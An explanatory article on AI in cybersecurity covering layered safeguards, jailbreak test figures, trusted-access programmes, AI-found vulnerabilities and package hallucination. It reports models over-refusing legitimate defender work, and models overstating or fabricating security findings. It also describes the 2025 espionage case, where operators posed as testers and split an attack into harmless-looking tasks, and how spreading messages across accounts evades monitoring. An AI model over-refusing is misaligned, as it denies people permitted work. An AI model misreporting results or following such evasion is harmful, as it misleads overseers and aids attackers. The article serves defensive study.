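A hypothetical example shows how slowly this evidence builds up. Suppose one in 10,000 people asking such questions is an attacker, and an attacker is three times as likely as a defender to send each message. After one message, the chance that the user is an attacker is only 0.03%. If each message adds independent evidence, the chance reaches about 40% after eight messages and 66% after nine. An attacker who spreads the nine messages evenly over three accounts keeps the chance below 0.3% on each.

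In its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assesses risk across whole operations and campaigns, because a user can combine permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and products into something harmful.

### The layers around Astra

The first layer is refusal training. OpenAI does part of this training in simulated work environments that it builds from records of real cyber-related use, so that Astra learns to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers.

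The next layer consists of classifiers, including activation probes. If a probe's score suggests harmful text is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check examines the content, then blocks the reply or lets it continue. A defender who triggers a false alarm may notice only a short delay. As in biology, a fast classifier also passes relevant conversations to a model that applies a written policy. For most users, this system blocks some help that Astra's training permits, such as linking several exploits or using agents to search for flaws on a large scale.

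Neither layer would catch the hospital thief if each message looked harmless. For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI therefore gives its monitoring systems more context, including evidence from other conversations. It also applies Astra's stricter refusal limits to these accounts, which rule out most dual-use requests. This spares ordinary users the stricter limits, but it works only once OpenAI suspects an account, so an attacker with a new account starts under the ordinary limits.

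The last layer is investigation after the event. Repeated attempts to link exploits together, for example, can lead to a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, restrict it or ban it. It can also invite the user to apply for trusted access, since someone who keeps asking about exploits may well do security work professionally. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can label requests with an identifier for each user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the company's other users.

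OpenAI runs a separate monitor that looks for unauthorised actions by Astra itself. The monitor can't always connect requests into a single history, because some come from outside software without a lasting identifier. A system that tried to infer a user's intent from the same requests would presumably have the same difficulty.

### What the 91.5% figure leaves out

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its fixed set of cyber jailbreaks (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9% to 64.1%). The share of successful attacks therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because OpenAI had AI attackers write the prompts to beat earlier models.

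The test left out the classifiers and account checks, so the figure does not measure how often an attack would get past the whole system. It also doesn't measure how often real users attempt a jailbreak, because the test set contained only jailbreak prompts.

It also doesn't show how many defenders Astra refuses. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's fastest and cheapest model of that generation, refused 87.5% of the same attacks, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

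The figure is also a poor guide to cases like the hospital's, because the jailbreak prompts seek help that OpenAI forbids, while the thief asks only for help that many users are allowed to get. Even on openly forbidden requests, Astra did worst on cyber. It refused 94.7% to 98.3% of attacks in the four other categories, which covered biology and violence.

OpenAI tested the full set of safeguards separately. Known cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on the ExploitBench test. OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks, found some that got Astra to help with exploits, and added protections against them. One part of its automated red-teaming used as much computation as a single A100 chip could do in nearly 23 years. Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the system and were told which layer had blocked them, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria.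 These tests are better evidence about the released product than the 91.5%, though OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist and aims to make them hard to find.

### Who gets trusted access

Developers often can't tell from the text of a request what it is for, so they also check who is asking. OpenAI runs trusted access through its Daybreak programme, which it divided into two tiers in August 2026. Anthropic merged two earlier programmes into its expanded Cyber Verification Program in October.

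| Tier | Who can apply | Work it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Organisations and individuals | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and testing repairs |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations and individuals | Advanced research on flaws, exploit development and authorised attacks, using specialised models |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Organisations and individuals | Security monitoring, incident response and malware analysis |
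| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations only | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins) and other simulated attacks |

Anthropic also has a third tier, Specialized Access. According to the Korean summary *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), Anthropic's higher tiers block less but require stronger proof of identity and tighter security. All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had previously offered only to some vetted American organisations.

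The rules for trusted accounts matter because these accounts have fewer safeguards, which makes them worth stealing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity checks, legal attestations, monitoring and restrictions on use among its conditions. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed hardware security keys, small devices that a thief would have to steal along with the password. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data. Those with Defense Access must also switch to a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys by 15 December.

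Access greatly affects what the models will do. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a flaw is real. The rate was 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Blue access, Astra completed only 3.5% of a set of more aggressive requests, such as getting around a login system.

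Daybreak Red is for that kind of work. On OpenAI's August version of the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% of requests with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available through Red, completed 95.0%. These rates are much better evidence of how readily the models comply than of how good their help is. They also suggest that an ordinary defender who needs an exploit to confirm a flaw usually won't get one from Astra without joining a programme.

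### The cost to everyone else

Well before Astra's release, defenders complained that AI models were blocking their work. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) quoted one researcher who said "even asking for a code review" set off the model's safeguards. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates from models across the industry.

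Anthropic says anyone can use its public models to review code, fix known problems and look for flaws in their own software, but that its classifiers may interrupt other legitimate work, such as analysing malware. It also says that its public models "block most cyber work", and that it is trying to reduce false alarms for people writing secure code.

OpenAI likewise expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* quoted OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin as saying that the same abilities that would help defenders fix serious weaknesses could make attackers more effective without the right safeguards. Some defenders agree. Suiche, who works at the security start-up Tolmo, said of Fable's restrictions that it was better to catch too many people at first and relax the limits later.

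Developers can reasonably start with strict blocking, because they can approve a blocked defender later but can't take back a working exploit. The delay still harms defenders, though. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes getting approval from Anthropic a few days after registering, which is quick for a research project but far too slow for a hospital with an intruder already in its network. Developers could reduce the harm by publishing how long approvals take and how often their systems block people who later prove to be legitimate.

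Some people will find it hard to join. OpenAI restricts access in places it considers high-risk, and a consultant who has promised clients not to share their data may be unable to accept Anthropic's retention rule. O'Shei worries most about independent open-source maintainers, who often have no security budget even though large companies depend on their software. They may receive many reports from well-funded teams with better tools, and later face attackers with equally good models.

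The most capable tools are also the most restricted. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved Daybreak Red customers. Researchers had used it to build working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers. Google's similar arrangement, Fairwind, gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

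OpenAI has tried to widen access. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, and will prioritise groups including open-source maintainers, water utilities and local governments. At the time, 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. Others can hire an approved security company to use the models for them, although the company keeps the access (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). This helps a bank that already pays for such services, but a volunteer software maintainer would need the subsidy.

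### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers can also pretend to be defenders. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on an operation it had noticed in mid-September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

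The operators told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences. They split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless without the wider context. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

The group's sustained activity eventually exposed it. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, informed affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its cyber classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. The case supports monitoring whole campaigns, but it also shows the weakness of relying on a pattern that takes time to appear, since some of the break-ins succeeded before Anthropic detected the group.

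Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That obstacle may not last. Astra has since broken into a hardened browser without guidance, and running an exploit to see if it works can expose many false claims without a person's help.

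### What threat reports count

AI companies regularly publish reports on the misuse they have found, and these help readers learn how attackers work. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money for keeping it private. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier to detect that kind of activity and shared technical details with other companies.

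The reports are much less useful for judging how well detection works. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024, including influence operations and scams as well as cyberattacks. That total would be the same whether OpenAI had missed ten other networks, and so caught about 80%, or missed 400, and so caught about 9%. A higher total the following year could mean more abuse, better detection or both.

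A company could estimate how many misuse campaigns it misses by comparing its cases with someone else's list. Suppose it knows of 40 campaigns, and investigators working for the victims independently find 20, ten of which are also on the company's list. The company has caught half of the investigators' cases, so if that rate holds generally, there were about 80 campaigns. The real number is probably higher, because both groups find noisy attacks more easily and may both miss quiet ones. Companies can also hire testers to run a known number of harmless imitation campaigns through ordinary accounts, then count how many their staff notice.

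## Checking security findings written by AI

Once defenders have access to a capable model, they have to work out which of its findings are right. A security report usually contains several claims, and a test that confirms one may reveal little about the others. Suppose a model reports a buffer overflow in a web server, caused by a missing length check. It rates the flaw critical, lists the affected versions, proposes a repair and names a criminal group that has been exploiting it.

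| Claim | How it could be wrong | Best check |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | The function does not exist, or other code already checks the length | Build the server and send the message that should crash it |
| Severity | Only an administrator can send such a message | Work out who can reach the code and what they would gain |
| Affected versions | The flaw arrived later than the report says | Run the same test on each release and find the change that introduced the flaw |
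| The repair | It stops this message but not a slightly different one, or it breaks something else | Repeat the test with variations, then run the project's own tests |
| Attribution | Another group uses the same tools, or nobody has exploited the flaw | Compare independent evidence from victims' logs, malware and the attackers' servers |

Software can do much of the checking of the flaw, the versions and the repair. Rating the severity requires someone who knows how people use the server. Attribution may remain uncertain even after a long investigation.

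### How false reports ended curl's bug bounty

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, explained how the project handles security reports in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). (A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws.) A team of seven experienced maintainers assessed each report, questioned the reporter and ran any test code. If the flaw was real, they set its severity together with the reporter and worked out a first patch, partly to make sure they understood the problem. The assessment alone could take days.

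curl also paid a bounty for confirmed vulnerabilities, and AI made it cheap to try for one. Stenberg's slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), include an AI-written report about a function that did not exist. The crash it described did not happen, and the debugger session and the processor's register contents were inventions. A debugger session is normally good evidence because it records what a program did when someone ran it. This one was just more generated text, which the maintainers could establish only by looking for the function and trying to cause the crash themselves.

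According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans did not work well because a user could create a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. curl closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. All these measures targeted the people sending reports, and none made it quicker to check whether a report was true.

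### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

*High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how, by April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but false ones had stopped being a problem. The maintainers were confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. Ending the payments may have discouraged some careless reporters. But people from many other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend, so better AI tools probably explain much of the change.

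In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that the hundreds of reports from recent months had all involved AI to some extent. Many included good code for reproducing the problem. The models were still bad at telling an ordinary bug from a vulnerability and at rating severity, though he added that human reporters have the same trouble.

Two AI scans of curl show how much it matters to check AI-written security findings. Someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model ran one in May, and Anthropic ran the other in November through OSS-Scanner, its free service for open-source projects.

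| The maintainers' verdict | Mythos, May 2026 | OSS-Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 4 |
| Total reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

The May report called all five of its findings "confirmed", but Stenberg and his colleagues accepted only one, a low-severity issue. Three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions. The model had apparently analyzed the code correctly without accounting for what the project promises its users.

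Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, judged the November reports to be high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". This disagreement arose partly because curl had recently raised its requirements for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. One finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Plausible reports also take longer to assess than absurd ones. According to Stenberg's slides, each report takes hours to days. If each of the 45 reports took four hours, the team would have spent 180 hours on them, or 36 hours per confirmed vulnerability. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that reports were arriving more than once a day, four to five times as often as in 2024, and that his wife had become worried about his working hours.

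The work made curl safer. By mid-November, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for 2026, compared with 188 published over curl's whole history as of May. To cope with the volume, curl has asked reporters since 26 October to post low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, noted that over 90% of submissions in recent years had fallen below high severity. The new policy makes mistaken severity ratings riskier, since a serious flaw rated as minor could become public before there is a patch. Reporters who are unsure can still submit privately.

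A scan that finds nothing doesn't show that the code is safe. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security had found anything more in curl. The security company AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, counted six new vulnerabilities with CVE entries. AISLE was advertising its product, but anyone can check the public CVE entries.

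### Proving a flaw before reporting it

An AI system can avoid reporting imaginary flaws if it has to demonstrate each one, for example with an input that crashes the program. DARPA, the US military's research agency, rewarded such proof in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. *SoK* (2026), a research review, describes the final as the largest evaluation of autonomous vulnerability analysis. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the company that finished second, teams scored points for finding flaws, proving they existed and patching them correctly, and earned more for speed and accuracy. The rules forbade human intervention.

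DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists' systems searched 54 million lines of code from real C and Java projects, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

| | Planted flaws | Other real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| In the code | 63 | Unknown |
| Found by at least one team | 54 | 18 |
| Patched by at least one team | 43 | 11 |

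The teams found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, or 80% of those they found. These figures combine the teams' results, so a company using only one of the systems should expect to find fewer. DARPA originally reported 70 planted flaws, so some news reports still give lower percentages. The average task cost about $152, and the average patch took 45 minutes.

Planting flaws lets the organisers measure recall, which nobody can do for curl because nobody knows how many flaws remain. But planted flaws may differ from natural ones. DARPA found similar success rates in C and Java for the planted flaws, but CyberScoop reported that all 11 patches for real flaws were in Java and that the six real flaws in C got none. The 18 real flaws are too few to show a general weakness in C. DARPA was still disclosing the flaws when it announced the results, so maintainers had not yet accepted the 11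 patches.

Requiring proof would have stopped the report about curl's nonexistent function, but it is much less useful for judging how serious a bug is. The OSS-Scanner findings came with code to reproduce them, but the maintainers classed 36 of the 45 as ordinary bugs.

### A programme that publishes its error rate

Anthropic uses Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities and publishes a running count of the results. Six outside security firms try to reproduce findings and judge whether they are real.

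| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by the firm | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed and rejected the other 367 (5.8%). Anthropic calls the 94.2% figure its "true positive rate", but it measures precision. Calculating a classifier's false positive rate would require counting all the harmless code that the models correctly ignored.

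Outside firms confirmed 94% of findings while curl's maintainers confirmed 11% because they used different criteria. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix. A bug in code that attackers can't normally reach could count as a success for Anthropic and as an ordinary bug for curl. In the November scan of curl, 41 of 45 findings (91%) were real problems, whether or not they affected security. The models appear to be good at finding defects but much worse at deciding which ones matter for security.

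The 94.2% figure may not apply to the 83% of candidates that no firm has reviewed, because the programme gives priority to serious findings. If it did apply to the 3,225 findings that Anthropic reported without outside review, about 190 of them would be false. Anthropic warns maintainers that these reports may contain false positives, and some projects ask for unreviewed findings anyway.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined an earlier version of these records for the security company VulnCheck. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Claude's ratings would therefore give maintainers little help in deciding which flaws to fix first. Eighteen findings described flaws that were already patched when Anthropic reported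 them, so a finding can describe a real flaw in an outdated version.

Garrity also doubted the true positive rate, then 91.4%, because the records listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when an edit gives it a new record. Duplicates were a real problem, though, and in November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many findings it had reported were copies of others.

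Anthropic considers patches a more reliable sign of impact than confirmations, though a slower one. Maintainers have patched about 12% of the findings reported to them. Some of the rest may be correct but unpatched because no one has had time to fix them.

### Packages that do not exist

A model's proposed fix can create a new risk if it relies on a package (a bundle of reusable code) that doesn't exist. Programmers usually install packages by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, so an attacker can register the invented name and upload malware under it. The next programmer who follows the same suggestion will install the malware. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

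In a 2025 USENIX Security study, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples in response to about 40,000 programming questions. *PackMonitor* (2026) reports that 19.7% of the packages recommended in the study were invented, with 205,474 different false names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

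*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models on the same questions in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries.

| Model | Package mentions that were invented | In Python | In JavaScript | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
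| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

The large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, at least for DeepSeek, the only open model tested. The best rate had barely changed in two years. Even at Haiku's rate, a programmer making 100 independent requests like those in the test would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one invented package. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of affected answers partly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. Among its remaining answers, the share was about 3.1%, higher than Haiku's or DeepSeek's. All five models are older than the leading models of December 2026.

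Attackers can register the names because anyone with an email address can upload a package for free, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Churilov estimates that collecting invented names on this scale would cost about $1,160 in model use. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a malicious package under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models if the registry's rules allowed the name.

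So far, attackers seem to have used this method rarely. About 1% of the invented names became real packages within six months, and one of them contained malware. At least 23 names that the models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries removed. Churilov had accidentally left a list of invented names public for six months, and found no sign that this sped up registration. The data ruled out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but not a rise from 1% to 3%.

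Checking whether a package exists stops working once an attacker registers the name, and it can fail even without an attacker. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the names they flagged already belonged to low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One was "pil", which is easy to confuse with the popular image library Pillow. Their tool therefore adds a classifier that examines the package's name and registry details. A company can be stricter and let its programmers and AI agents install only packages approved in advance.

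The check can also produce false alarms. Some Python packages are installed under one name and used in a program under another, and Churilov had to remove 26 names from an earlier list because the models' code was correct.

### Threat intelligence

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, such as which group ran a campaign, which flaws it used and which organisations it targeted. Security teams receive more of it than they can read, so they want models to extract the important facts. In 2025, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma tested three models on 350 threat intelligence reports. They found that the models did not perform well enough on reports of realistic length, gave inconsistent answers and were overconfident. Giving the models worked examples or further training helped only partly.

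Overconfidence is particularly harmful in attribution because analysts use the model's confidence to decide what to act on. Suppose a model attributes 100 attacks with 90% confidence each and is correct on 60 of them. A team that acts on everything above 80% would pursue the wrong group 40 times. Inconsistency is easier to notice, since an analyst can repeat the question.

These results come from models that are now well over a year old, so they are poor evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. A team can measure this itself by testing a model on old reports whose main facts its analysts have already established. It should score extraction separately from attribution, since a faithful summary of a report that blamed the wrong group will repeat the mistake. Few attributions can be checked as easily as the passwords Claude reported during the 2025 espionage campaign, which the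 attackers could test by trying to log in.

### What the proofs for 123 libraries guarantee

For some flaws, defenders can now get a formal proof, which is stronger evidence than a scan that found nothing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. For example, verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

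The project started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Even an eight-byte input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years, so fuzzing can't try every input, while a proof can cover them all.

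EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the guarantee that each of 239 small test programs that call the libraries will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into their code). The guarantee covers only these programs and input sizes, and it holds only within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

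| Limit of the proofs | What they do not cover |
|---|---|
| 239 test programs | Parts of a library that these programs never use |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger files |
| One thread at a time | Errors that occur when two threads change the same data at once |
| A modelled RISC-V and Linux system | The same library compiled for another processor, or faults in real hardware |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong results that cause none of these |

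A bug that only makes a program return a wrong result can still be a serious vulnerability. Anthropic's vulnerability programme found a critical flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that let attackers forge certificates, which programs use to confirm that they have reached the right server. A program can accept a forged certificate without crashing. Stenberg judged that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented only 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Proving that curl cannot crash might rule out a few more, but most of the 81 would probably remain.

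The proofs also apply only to the exact code that Claude checked. In some cases, Claude first found and patched bugs, so the guarantee doesn't cover anyone still using the unpatched version. A later update to the library needs a new proof. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026), and only a proof checker can go through them in full.

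Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs have become easier to produce, the difficulty has shifted to choosing the right properties, models and assumptions. They were writing before the 123-library announcement, about a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 translated a program into a formal language and found real bugs. Such a translation can differ from the program people run. Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided this problem by proving properties of the compiled code, the instructions the processor executes. They still had to rely on their model of the processor and operating system, and someone still has to decide which properties each library should have besides not crashing.
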